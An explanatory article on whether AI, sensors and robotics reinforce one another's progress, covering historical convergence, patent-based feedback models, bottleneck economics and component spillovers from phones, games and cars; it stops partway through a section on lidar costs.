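# How AI, sensors and robotics drive one another's progress, and whether this brings more capable systems sooner

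## What does it mean to say that AI, sensors and robotics are converging?

Artificial intelligence (AI), sensors and robotics are fields of engineering that developed largely apart and now use much of one another's work. AI is software for tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising objects or making plans. Most of it today consists of neural networks, which are programs that get their behaviour from training on examples instead of from hand-written rules. Sensors turn the physical world into data. Robots need the sensors that engineers call perception hardware: cameras, microphones, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and devices that register motion, force and touch. Robotics is the building of software-controlled machines that move and handle things. According to many forecasts, progress in each field speeds up the other two, so very capable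 machines will arrive sooner than the record of any one field would suggest.

When a robot arm picks up a cup, a camera first records the table. A neural network computes from the picture where the cup is and how the fingers should close on it, and motors carry out the movement. Touch sensors in the fingertips then measure the grip, the camera takes another picture, and the network corrects the movement if the cup is slipping. This cycle repeats many times a second. AI, sensors and robotics each supply a part of the system, and a poor part from any of them is enough to make the arm drop the cup.

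The cycle of measuring, deciding and moving is a control loop inside one machine. A robot arm can repeat it all day, picking up cups, without advancing any field. Forecasters mean a different loop, in which progress in one field drives progress in another over months or years.

Separate technology fields converge when they increasingly use one another's parts, methods and data, so that progress in one affects progress in the others. The robot arm is an example if its camera comes from the phone industry and its network from research on sorting photographs. A spillover is a one-way benefit that progress in one field brings to another. Cheaper phone cameras help the arm, for example, but robots can come to depend more and more on phone parts without improving phones in return.

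A feedback loop is a closed chain of spillovers, in which progress in one field leads to advances in others that then bring more progress in the first. Suppose the arm records every grasp and its makers train the network on the recordings. The arm then drops fewer cups, so customers buy more arms, and those arms close the loop by recording more grasps for training. The effect may still fade. If the first million recordings halve the number of dropped cups but the next million barely change it, the loop soon brings little further improvement.

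Finally, acceleration means a growth rate that keeps rising, though people often use the word for any growth that looks steep on a chart. If a robot arm handles 10% more cups an hour each year, its output grows exponentially. The yearly gain gets bigger, but the growth rate stays at 10%. If a better camera raises the rate to 15% and it stays there, the rate has risen only once. Growth would be accelerating if the rate rose from 10% to 12%, then 15%, then 19%.

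### Where the idea came from

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg wrote about "technological convergence" long before anyone applied the phrase to AI. His *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963) studied the American makers of lathes, milling machines and grinders. Guns, sewing machines and bicycles have little in common for buyers, but they posed the same problems for manufacturers because all three needed metal parts cut, shaped and finished to close tolerances. Solutions from one industry therefore spread to others. Gunmakers' methods of forging metal in shaped dies reached sewing-machine factories in 1856. A sewing-machine plant in Hartford made the first "Columbia" bicycle in 1878, and lathes that toolmakers had developed for bicycle wheel hubs later turned crankpins for locomotives.

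Toolmakers also benefited from their customers. Car makers demanded stronger and more automatic machine tools, and gave toolmakers mechanisms to copy. The machines that made the Colt revolver had an arrangement of parts taken from the revolver itself. *'Glorious Times'* (MacLeod and Nuvolari, 2009) describes Rosenberg's explanation for such cases. One kind of machine tool could serve many industries with small changes, so the market was large enough to support specialist toolmakers. These specialists learned from their most demanding customers and passed that knowledge on to the rest. What users learned also flowed back to the toolmakers, which Rosenberg thought sped up innovation further.

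That last step is a claim about rates, which no number of cases of borrowing can establish. Rosenberg and Edward Ames compared two countries in 1968 and argued that American toolmaking specialised more than British toolmaking did and innovated faster as a result. But the historian A. E. Musson objected that Britain had a specialised engineering industry earlier than the United States, and led in steam engines, textile machinery, locomotives and machine tools until at least the 1860s. Musson accepted Rosenberg's general account of how the industry developed, so his objection undoes the comparison that would have tied convergence to speed, but not the case for convergence itself. MacLeod and Nuvolari's work on British patents broadly supports the view that machine-making was the main source of technical progress in the period, although it employed only about 3% of manufacturing workers in 1851.

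The analysis also works well for computing. *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned* (Bresnahan, 2019) applies it to information technology, and again emphasizes a competitive supplying industry that pools knowledge from its customers. Neural networks now play a role similar to the lathe's, since one family of training methods works for photographs, speech and the movements of robot arms.

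In 2002 the word took on a much broader meaning. *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce, predicted that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would merge as scientists learned to work with matter at the molecular scale. It treated robots and wearable sensors as applications, not as converging fields of their own. The report argued for funding research and gave no theory of how fast the merged fields would grow.

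The inventor Ray Kurzweil had published such a theory a year earlier. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a process of evolution in which each generation of tools helps to make the next, so that the pace of change itself grows exponentially. The essay includes a small model of computing. Let V be computing power per unit of cost, and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power. Put together, with k as a constant, these give

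dW/dt = kW, and so W = W₀e^(kt).

This is a closed loop, and its growth rate is k for ever. Kurzweil calls the result "accelerating", but by the definition above it is steady exponential growth. To get a rising growth rate the essay adds spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially as well:

dW/dt = kN(t)W.

The growth rate is now kN(t), so it rises as spending, N, rises. Kurzweil explains the rise in spending by a second loop, in which better returns attract more money. In his equations, though, spending grows over time at a rate that doesn't depend on returns, so the acceleration is an assumption of the model.

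In Kurzweil's plot of 49 calculating machines, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by the time of the essay. This is acceleration in the strict sense, but only for one technology. Kurzweil discusses the other fields only in words, attributing the expected outcome to "manifold intertwined technological revolutions". The equations have no term for sensors or robots, or for any contribution they might make to computing.

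By the 2020s the idea had become part of business advice. The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025) matches 238 component technologies from eight domains, among them AI, robotics and "spatial intelligence", and narrows the results to 23 patterns of combination. *8 technologies, '3Cs' and one new innovation paradigm* (Bheemaiah and Kuang, 2025) describes the three-part scheme behind the report. Combination means joining technologies of different maturity. Convergence, used more narrowly than usual, means using those combinations to enter new chains of suppliers and customers. Compounding follows when adoption spreads and costs fall, which makes further combinations possible.

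A year later, the World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence* (2026) no longer gives the impression that these are stages. It describes a feedback loop in which all three run in parallel and reinforce one another, and each round of compounding starts a new round of combination. The report also found that new combinations tend to move bottlenecks instead of removing them. A bottleneck is the slowest necessary part of a process, which limits the whole however fast the other parts become. Lighter materials and better chemistry made lithium-ion batteries practical, but then heat, charging speed and the supply of minerals became the limits. Such limits can hold a technology back for decades. According to the report, electric cars existed in the late nineteenth century but then stalled, partly because they lacked good batteries and partly because there was no system of manufacturing, charging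 and repair around them.

The two editions are weak evidence. The analysts chose their 23 patterns for having established applications and recent breakthroughs, which leaves out combinations that failed. The companies' success stories also give no growth rates.

### The argument in four premises

Forecasters have built these ideas into an argument about what is coming, as the roboticist Gill Pratt did for robotics in 2015. They seldom write the premises out. There are four:

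1. Progress in each field depends on progress in the others.
2. The dependence runs in closed loops.
3. The loops are strong and quick enough to raise the growth rate.
4. The result is more capable systems, and not only cheaper or more numerous ones.

Dependence is the easiest of these to test. Engineers can change one part, such as the camera or the neural network, keep the rest of the robot the same, and count how many cups it drops. Historians can trace the falling price of a part to the industry that paid for its development. If one field kept up its pace while the others stood still, that would count against the premise, and AI comes close to doing this. Language models improved for years on text and computer code with almost no contribution from robots, so robotics may well depend on AI more than the reverse.

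Establishing a closed loop requires tracing one benefit through every step. A robot company would need to show that recordings from its customers' machines improved its model, by how much, and that the improvement put more machines to work. Evidence for each step from a different company or laboratory is not enough, because the owners of the recordings may not share them, or the improvement may be too small for customers to care about. The premise would also be weaker if developers could get the same improvement more cheaply from simulation or from videos of people, since the robots in use would then add little.

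The third premise is the hardest to establish because it requires a growth rate that keeps rising over several turns of the loop, after allowing for larger budgets. That allowance matters because, as Kurzweil's model illustrates, money invested for other reasons can produce the same curve. Steady growth or a single step up would count against the premise. Delay matters as much as strength, because a loop that runs through a software update can turn in weeks, while one that runs through a new chip factory takes years. How strong a loop must be before growth rates rise can be calculated exactly.

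A robot arm that costs a tenth as much as the old one but still drops wet glasses benefits its buyers, but it is no more capable. Evidence for the fourth premise would be machines that do tasks no earlier machine could do at any price, or that handle objects and rooms absent from their training. Falling prices and growing numbers of machines, which make up a large part of what industry reports count, do not settle whether the premise is true. They are still relevant, because cheap arms sell in quantity and many arms can record a lot of data.

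Some of these premises could be true while others are false. One-way spillovers could bring capable robots years earlier without a feedback loop, so capable systems would arrive sooner even though progress was not accelerating. Conversely, a strong feedback loop might fill warehouses with ever cheaper machines that still do only the same few things.

### The links between the fields

Whether any loop closes depends on five links.

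| Link | What passes along it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors to robots | Cheaper and finer measurements of the surroundings | The software or the hand is the real limit |
| AI to robots and sensors | Models that recognise, plan and control; software that gets more out of a given sensor | Skill with language and images does not carry over to movement |
| Robots to data | Recordings from machines at work | The recordings stay private, or repeat the same easy cases |
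| Physical data to general AI | Examples of objects, forces and places, for models used far beyond robotics | Text and video already hold most of what such models can use |
| Machines to hardware | Automated research on materials and devices; robots that build robots | Experiments, construction and supply chains keep their own pace |

Some of these are already in commercial use. The World Economic Forum describes Gecko Robotics, whose inspection robots measure corrosion in industrial equipment. Manufacturers feed the measurements into digital twins, simulations they update to match the real plant, which makes the simulations more accurate. The robots' data are valuable, but they improve a model of one customer's equipment rather than AI in general. The materials company Deep Principle connects laboratory robots and AI models into an automated cycle of experiments, which has cut costs by up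 to 80% in some projects. The savings are a spillover from AI and robotics to materials research. They become part of a loop only if the new materials are used in better chips, sensors or motors.

The link from machines to hardware is also the oldest. Karl Marx, whose account of machinery Rosenberg built on, dated the making of machines by machines to about 1850. According to MacLeod and Nuvolari, he expected it to lead to self-sustaining growth.

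The links combine into loops that differ widely in reach. In the shortest loop, robots record data, the data improve the model that controls robots, and better control leads to more robots in use. This loop can run without the fourth link, but then its benefits stay within robotics. A wider loop needs physical data to improve general AI models, so that software, science and the design of the next sensors also benefit. In the widest loop, AI and robots in laboratories and factories would speed up the making of the chips, sensors and machines they depend on. This loop is also the slowest, because every cycle includes building something.

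## When do links between fields make progress accelerate?

Depending on its strength, a feedback loop between AI, sensors and robotics could either raise the growth rates of all three to a new steady level or keep raising them. Anton Pichler, François Lafond and J. Doyne Farmer published a model in 2020 that specifies how strong the feedback must be for growth rates to keep rising, and they estimated its actual strength from American patents. In their model, rapid progress in one field speeds up the others, whereas many economists who study AI prefer a model in which the slowest field holds the others back.

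### Growth in a network of fields

Pichler and colleagues start with the amount of new knowledge that a field produces in a year. This depends on research effort, R, and on the stocks of existing knowledge, K, that the field's researchers draw on. For field i,

new knowledge = Rᵢ^α × (K₁^Wᵢ₁ × K₂^Wᵢ₂ × …)^β.

The weights W measure how much field i relies on each field, including itself. To calculate them, Pichler and colleagues counted the citations from each class of patents to every other class, dropped the links that chance alone could explain, and scaled the rest so that each field's weights add up to 1. If a third of the citations in sensor patents point to AI patents, AI has a weight of 1/3 in sensors.

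The exponent α is the percentage by which a field's output of new knowledge grows when research effort grows by 1%. The exponent β, the feedback strength, is the percentage by which that output grows when all the stocks the field draws on grow by 1%.

Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add. Let λᵢ be the yearly growth of research effort in field i, and gᵢ the growth of its knowledge. Once growth has settled down, the yearly output and the total stock grow at the same rate, so

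gᵢ = αλᵢ + β(Wᵢ₁g₁ + Wᵢ₂g₂ + …).

Every field has an equation like this, and they must all hold at once. With I for the identity matrix, the joint solution is

g* = α(I − βW)⁻¹λ.

Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with two technologies. Research effort grows by 2% a year in one and 5% in the other, and α and β are both 0.5. If each technology builds only on its own knowledge, their knowledge also grows at 2% and 5%. If each draws half its knowledge from the other, the rates become 2.75% and 4.25%. The link speeds up the slow technology and slows down the fast one because each now relies partly on the other.

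The average is 3.5% in both cases, so linking the technologies did not raise overall growth. The feedback strength stayed at 0.5, and the link only changed which technology's knowledge it applies to. Technologies can therefore converge a great deal without advancing faster on average. A sensor maker that comes to rely on AI advances faster only if AI is advancing faster than what the sensor maker relied on before.

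Extra research in one technology still speeds up the other. If research growth in the slow technology doubles to 4%, that technology's own growth rises from 2.75% to 4.25%. Its neighbour's growth also rises, from 4.25% to 4.75%, but only because the two are linked.

The size of this effect depends heavily on β. The table shows how much each field's growth rate eventually rises if research effort in AI starts growing one percentage point faster. It assumes that AI, sensors and robotics each draw equally on all three fields, so every weight is 1/3.

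| Feedback strength β | Extra growth in sensors, and in robotics | Extra growth in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33α points | 1.33α points |
| 0.85 | 1.89α points | 2.89α points |
| 0.9 | 3α points | 4α points |
| 0.94 | 5.22α points | 6.22α points |

These totals build up in rounds. The extra research adds α points to growth in AI. Each of the three fields takes a third of its knowledge from AI, so each then gains a further α × β/3. Because all three are now growing faster, each gains again in the next round, and every new gain is β times the last. The gains halve each round at β = 0.5 and soon become negligible, but at β = 0.9 they shrink by only a tenth each round, so most of the total comes from later rounds.

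### The threshold

For fields with equal growth rates, the equations reduce to a single line that shows how the growth rate itself changes:

(dg/dt)/g = αλ − (1 − β)g.

Growing research effort pushes the growth rate up. When β is below 1, the second term pulls it down, and does so more strongly as growth gets faster. The growth rate rises until the two effects balance, then settles at αλ/(1 − β). With α at 0.5 and research effort growing by 4% a year, it settles at 4% if β = 0.5 and at 20% if β = 0.9. A loop below the threshold can therefore greatly speed up progress without making it accelerate forever. If research effort stops growing, only the second term remains and the growth rate slowly falls towards zero.

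When the feedback strength β is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant if research effort is constant and keeps climbing if effort rises. Kurzweil's two equations, one with a constant growth rate and one in which spending raises it, both assume this value. When β is above 1, the growth rate rises even if research effort stays constant, and the stock of knowledge would become infinite within a finite time. Real technologies would reach some limit first, but until then their growth rate would keep rising.

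Even below the threshold, growth rates rise while the fields move towards their new steady state, which can take a very long time. In the three-field example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, if research effort had been growing by 4% a year in every field, the extra point of research growth in AI eventually adds 1.5 points to growth in sensors. The equations imply that even half of that gain takes more than three decades to arrive. Pichler and colleagues left out the transition for simplicity and fitted their model to the steady state, but a forecast for the next ten or twenty years needs to include it.

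The model also treats research effort as determined outside the model, which leaves out a loop that many AI forecasters consider the most important one, in which AI systems do research themselves. If research effort grows by η% whenever knowledge grows by 1%, the total feedback strength is β + αη, which can exceed 1 even if β does not. With β at 0.9 and α at 0.5, any η above 0.2 would be enough. We cannot tell from the patent estimates whether this is likely, because they give only the product of α and λ, and because human researchers did nearly all the work behind the patents.

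### What patents show about the strength of the feedback

Pichler and colleagues used almost 10 million US patents granted between 1836 and 2017. They fitted the model to the years from 1947 onwards, so older patents count only where later ones cite them. They estimated β at 0.85 from growth over one year, 0.93 over five years and 0.94 over ten. The statistical errors are below 0.01, so within the model the feedback is strong but stays below the threshold of 1. Small differences in β matter a lot this close to 1, because the loop multiplies the effect of growing research effort by 1/(1 − β), which is about 7 at the lowest estimate and about 17 at the highest.

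To test the model, they refitted it to data from 1947 to 2002 and forecast the number of patents in each class from 2003 to 2017. They compared these forecasts with extrapolations of each class from its own past alone. The network model reduced the percentage error by about 20 percentage points on average (for example, from 60% to 40%), and by 28 points when they also knew how fast the neighbouring classes would grow. Without that knowledge, the network model did significantly better in 41% of classes and significantly worse in 18%.

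This is good evidence for spillovers but weaker evidence for a powerful loop. The forecasts worked best when Pichler and colleagues followed spillovers through only three links, because with β so close to 1 the full calculation magnifies every error. Three links are just enough to go from AI to sensors to robotics and back to AI. At β = 0.9, the effects up to that point make up only about a third of the total. The forecasts did not test the other two thirds, which come from further turns of the loop.

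A patent is also a legal claim to an invention, not a measure of performance, so twice as many patents in a class need not mean sensors that are twice as accurate. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that firms were getting more patents for a given amount of research, while US productivity growth stayed fairly flat. A model that predicts patents well may therefore predict performance badly. Pichler and colleagues leave the relation between patenting and falling costs to future research.

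Measures of performance at least suggest values on the same side of the threshold. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models research with an exponent similar to β. He cites evidence that it is below 1 both for economic growth and for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But that exponent captures how a field's own past progress affects its research, and leaves out most of what the field might gain from neighbouring fields.

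Shared booms are a more serious problem for the estimate of β. Suppose a change in the law made patents easier to get, and every class grew by an extra 10%. Because each class grew along with its neighbours, the fitted β would be close to 1 even though no knowledge had passed between them. Pichler and colleagues' estimate is open to this error because they compare each class with its neighbours in the same period, and their equation has a separate constant for each class but no term for the year. They describe further checks in a supplement, with a fixed network, another kind of statistical model and controls for class size, but do not mention year effects. Knowing the neighbours' growth improved the forecasts most in 2009, by about 63%, which is also suspicious because a recession hit many industries at once that year.

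Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, guarded against shared booms much more carefully. They used 1.8 million US patents applied for from 1975 to 2004, and mapped the citations between fields up to 1994. For each later year, they predicted a field's patenting from the previous ten years of patenting in its upstream fields, which are the fields it cites. They left out each field's citations to itself, and included terms for every field and every year. One of their examples involves a field close to sensors. Patents on coatings and patents on nuclear and X-ray technology were about equally common from 1975 to 1984. The X-ray field drew about a quarter of its outside knowledge from electrical measurement and testing, which then grew much more slowly than the branch of chemistry that coatings relied on. After 1995, patenting grew twice as fast in coatings as in the X-ray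 field.

Across 36 broad fields, a 10% rise in predicted patenting went with an 8.5% rise in actual patenting, though the standard error is large and the data are compatible with anything from about 5% to 12%. When Acemoglu and colleagues divided the patents into 353 narrower classes, the figure dropped to between 3% and 4%, so the apparent strength of a spillover depends a good deal on where the boundaries between fields are drawn. The 36-field estimate, a ratio of 0.85, also differs from Pichler's β because it measures the response to recent patents in other fields and leaves out a field's own knowledge.

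They also checked whether downstream fields, the ones that build on a given field, predicted its patents as well as upstream fields did. If shared demand explained the link, both should have predicted patents equally well, but the upstream fields mattered most. The results held after the removal of any single broad field, but depended on keeping at least some of the computer and communication fields. The evidence for spillovers therefore comes largely from the digital technologies that AI grew out of, and it would be risky to assume that motors and gearboxes spread their benefits in the same way.

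Citations are an imperfect measure because applicants sometimes cite strategically and habits differ between fields. Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023), in *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, instead linked 128 sectors by the wording of 6.5 million patents. They found that a burst of innovation among a sector's neighbours raised the sector's own innovation within about five years, and then the effect vanished. Their results held after they controlled for anything that affected all sectors in a given year. A single burst should fade like this if the feedback is below the threshold. But sectors responded to such bursts only in the most recent decades, so Pichler's estimate, an average over about seventy years, may understate how strongly fields affect one another now.

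Some patent classes are linked by closed, self-reinforcing loops of citation, and these loops are associated with rapid patenting. *Technology networks* (Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues, 2018) compared classes inside such loops with classes outside them. At the start of the data, the average class outside a loop had half as many patent applications a year as the average class inside one. By 2011, it had a tenth as many. Part of the gap may arise because a class with many applications attracts more citations, which makes it more likely to end up in a loop.

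### When the slowest part sets the pace

The Pichler model multiplies the fields' stocks of knowledge together, so enough progress in one field can always make up for a standstill in another. With β at 0.9 and a weight of 1/3, a tenfold increase in AI knowledge doubles the output of sensor research, and each further tenfold increase doubles it again, without limit. Many engineers would doubt this. Better software can help to design a force sensor, but somebody still has to build the sensor and press on it a million times to see if it lasts.

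Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the general point in a passage that The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes. They wrote that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Economists express this with a formula in which the parts of a process are complements. If part i has weight wᵢ and becomes xᵢ times faster, the whole becomes

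(w₁x₁^θ + w₂x₂^θ + …)^(1/θ)

times faster, where the weights add up to 1. The exponent θ determines how well the parts can replace one another. The formula has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ). As θ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula turns into the kind of multiplication that Pichler and colleagues use. When θ is negative, σ is below 1 and the slow parts dominate.

Suppose a company needs ten months to develop a new version of a robot. Design and programming take eight months, and building and testing the prototype takes two. AI then makes the design and programming ten times faster. For steps that follow one another, θ is −1, and the formula gives

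1/(0.8/10 + 0.2/1) = 1/0.28 ≈ 3.6.

The eight months shrink to 0.8, so the cycle takes 2.8 months and is 3.6 times faster. If AI made the design and programming a hundred times faster, the cycle would be 4.8 times faster. Even if that work took no time, the prototype would still take two months, so the cycle can't become more than five times faster.

The case with θ = −1 is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Benjamin Jones applies the formula to research and also lets laboratories reallocate their money. If the work that used to take 80% of the budget becomes free, a laboratory can spend five times as much on the rest, and the maximum speedup rises from 5-fold to 25-fold. Reallocation helps only if extra spending speeds up the remaining steps. A company can hire more technicians to assemble prototypes faster,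 but it can't shorten a two-month endurance test by spending more.

In 2019, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated θ for hundreds of fields of science and technology and found it to be below 0 in every field and close to −1 in the median one. They compared teams of different people, though, and machines and people may not combine in the same way.

With θ at −1, the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Jones assumes that machines and other equipment account for about a third of research spending. If all of this equipment became infinitely good at what it already does, research would progress 2.25 times faster. If only half of it improved this much, because AI does nothing for microscopes and buildings, research would progress 1.44 times faster. The gains become much larger when machines also take over the work of researchers. Infinitely capable machines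 would make progress 4 times faster if they took over a quarter of that work, 10 times faster if they took over about half, and 225 times faster if they took over 90%.

Jones adds that bottlenecks can occur at two levels. Slow steps hold back research on each component, and the slowest component holds back the product. A robot's hand, for instance, may improve slowly because every design needs physical testing, and the hand then limits what the robot can do, however good its camera and neural network are.

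### Weak links and the growth of the whole economy

Charles Jones calls the slow parts "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3 between the tasks that make up the economy, well below the 0.5 in the robot example. They calculate that if machines could do infinitely well all the work that software now does, total output would rise by at most 2%, for any elasticity up to 0.5. They use half of all paid work as a rough stand-in for everything people can do at a computer. If machines did that half infinitely well, output would still rise by less than a fifth.

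Their most striking evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, so if cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should be spending a growing share of their money on it. The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. We would expect this fall if computing complements other inputs rather than easily replacing them. The earlier rise also fits if computers were then taking over new tasks unusually fast.

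Jones and Tonetti also estimate that the American private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if machines had kept improving but had not taken over any more tasks. This result is shakier than the one about computers, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the measured advantage of machines over people, on which the result depends, nearly disappears.

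A model with weak links can still contain a feedback loop. In simulations of one such model, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links are gone and machines make everything, including more machines. If people have to do 3% of the tasks for ever, growth eventually falls back to about 0.5% a year. The outcome therefore depends on the last few per cent of tasks, which are also the ones people know least about.

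Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. The main dispute is over how long that will remain true. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the inputs to Jones and Tonetti's formula without disputing the formula itself. It predicts that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario, chiefly because it expects automation to come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each side takes production bottlenecks.

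### How to tell which model is right

For AI, sensors and robotics, the two models differ mainly in how well progress in one field can make up for slow progress in another. One way to test this is to see what happens when a field that is already ahead advances further. In the Pichler model, each tenfold advance in AI helps sensor research by the same percentage as the last. In the bottleneck model, the returns shrink quickly. For the robot company, the first tenfold speed-up in design and programming made the whole cycle 3.6 times faster, and the second made it only about a third faster again.

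Spending also gives evidence of how the fields combine. If their stocks of knowledge simply multiply, each part of the work should keep a roughly constant share of the budget as it gets cheaper or better. If the parts are complements, the improving part's share should shrink. A robot maker whose AI tools got much better would then spend a growing share of its budget on hands, motors and physical tests. Company accounts could show this, if the analysis allows for the new tasks that AI takes on in the meantime.

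Engineers can run the cleanest test on a single machine, by fitting a robot with an old or new camera and an old or new neural network and measuring how fast it works with each of the four combinations. If the new camera speeds up the robot by the same percentage with either network, the parts behave as in the Pichler model. If the camera helps little with the old network but a lot with the new one, the old network was the bottleneck. Jones proposes similar experiments on research itself, varying how well individual tasks are done and measuring how much the final result changes.

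The two models may also both be right, at different stages. Parts of a finished robot can be complements even when advances in one of the fields that produce them help the others. The robot's progress then depends on whether these spillovers reach its slowest part. If AI helps engineers design better hands, progress in AI removes the bottleneck, though possibly after a long delay. The hand still limits the robot if AI mostly helps engineers write better software.

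None of these tests would show whether the feedback is above the threshold. Only a long record of growth rates could do that, and analysts would have to correct it for shared booms and larger budgets.

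## How much have sensors and robots gained from progress elsewhere?

Computing provides the best measurements of how much one technology can help others. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, predicting how proteins fold, and drilling for oil. None of these fields involves robots, but weather forecasters and oil companies use computers to interpret large numbers of sensor readings, as a robot's perception software does on a smaller scale.

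| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of the variation in performance that computing power explains | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil drilling (BP only) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

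Elo points rate players by their results, and a lead of 242 points is enough to score about 80% against an opponent.

The main finding is that exponential growth in computing power bought only linear improvement. For three-day forecasts by the US weather agency, the fitted line is

error = 5.00 − 0.33 × log₁₀C,

where C is computing power in billions of calculations per second and the error is in degrees Fahrenheit. Going from 1 to 10 on that scale removes a third of a degree, and so does going from 1 million to 10 million. A whole degree therefore takes about a thousand times as much computing power. The reason is partly geometric. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the boxes in length, width and height means eight times as many of them. Chess programs face a similar explosion. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions,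 and looking six ahead means checking a million.

The weather agency's computing power grew by about 50% a year, or tenfold every five to six years, so its forecasts improved at a steady rate. If a tenfold increase took eleven years, forecasts would improve half as fast. The agency could maintain the old pace by buying more machines, but its spending would grow exponentially. For this reason, Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow in many fields as chips improve more slowly.

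Whether progress is linear depends on how it is measured, however. Each extra 242 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about four, so chess programs' linear gains in Elo points were exponential gains in their odds of winning. The same is not true of forecast error, because degrees are not a logarithmic scale.

The percentages in the table probably also overstate computing's contribution. Satellites and algorithms improved during the same decades, and a line fitted to computing power alone includes their effects. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields have run experiments in which more computing gave better results, and that organisations wouldn't have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it otherwise. That is good evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't show how much. They also cite a finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer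 would have played as well as Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, which shows how much software improvements can achieve on old hardware. The oil result is the weakest. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold in two decades, which at 43 points per tenfold increase would have added more than 200 percentage points to its success rate. The 43-point figure makes sense only with a very large allowance for new oil getting harder to find.

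Oil drilling shows how computing can make a sensor more useful. Oil companies send sound waves into the ground and record the echoes. Until about 1982, their computers were too weak to build a three-dimensional picture from the recordings. Wells drilled with such a picture succeed about 70% of the time, compared with 30–35% for wells drilled without one.

### Parts from phones and games

Robots also gain when their makers buy parts that other industries have already made cheap. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a study of the robotics supply chain for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists Sony's cameras, NXP's control chips and CATL's batteries as good enough for many robots. Nearly all such suppliers also serve other markets, because robot makers rarely buy enough to support a product line on their own.

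Robots got inexpensive cameras and motion sensors from the phone industry. When Apple's iPhone 4 came out in 2010, the research firm iSuppli took one apart and estimated that its main camera cost about $10 and its gyroscope, a chip that measures rotation, less than $3. A small drone also needs a gyroscope to stay level and a camera to see where it is going. Chris Anderson, who co-founded the drone maker 3D Robotics, called such parts the "peace dividend" of the smartphone wars. The French company Parrot began selling a camera drone for $299 in 2010.

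Without phones, motion sensors would still have become fairly cheap, since carmakers were already buying them for airbags and stability control, and Nintendo was buying them for game controllers. Small, good cameras are harder to imagine without phones, because no other product sold in such numbers.

Robotics has benefited from the phone industry but has done little in return to automate phone assembly. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, announced in 2011 that it would put a million robots in its factories by 2014. By 2016 it had installed 40,000, according to VerWey.

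Robotics laboratories got a cheap depth camera from the video game industry. Microsoft released the Kinect in November 2010 for about $150 so that people could play Xbox games by moving their bodies. Earlier depth cameras had cost laboratories several thousand dollars. The Kinect projected a pattern of infrared dots and calculated the distance to each part of the scene from how the pattern shifted. Within days of its release, hobbyists had written software to connect it to an ordinary computer, and researchers were soon using it to map rooms and find objects. The robotics company Willow Garage built a low-cost research robot, the TurtleBot, around it.

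Laboratories would probably have waited years for a depth camera at that price if it had depended on their own orders. Robotics gave game players almost nothing in return. Laboratories also had no say in the camera's future, and Microsoft stopped making the Kinect in 2017 after gamers lost interest. VerWey describes the same risk for robot makers today, because their suppliers are likely to put their main customers first when demand shifts.

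### Lidar from cars

Lidar's history is more complicated, because robotics came first. The inventor David Hall built a prototype for a 2005 race between driverless vehicles, according to his company, Velodyne. Two years later, five of the six finishers in the next race carried the resulting product, which used 64 laser beams. It cost about $80,000, as Mobility Engineering's *Lower-Cost Lidar Is Key to Self-Driving Future* reported, and a smaller 32-beam model cost about $40,000. Few robots could justify such prices. One exception was RoboSimian, an ape-like robot from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which was due to carry the 32-beam model in a 2015 competition, according to Automotive Industries' *Technology breakthrough reduces costs of driverless cars* (2015).

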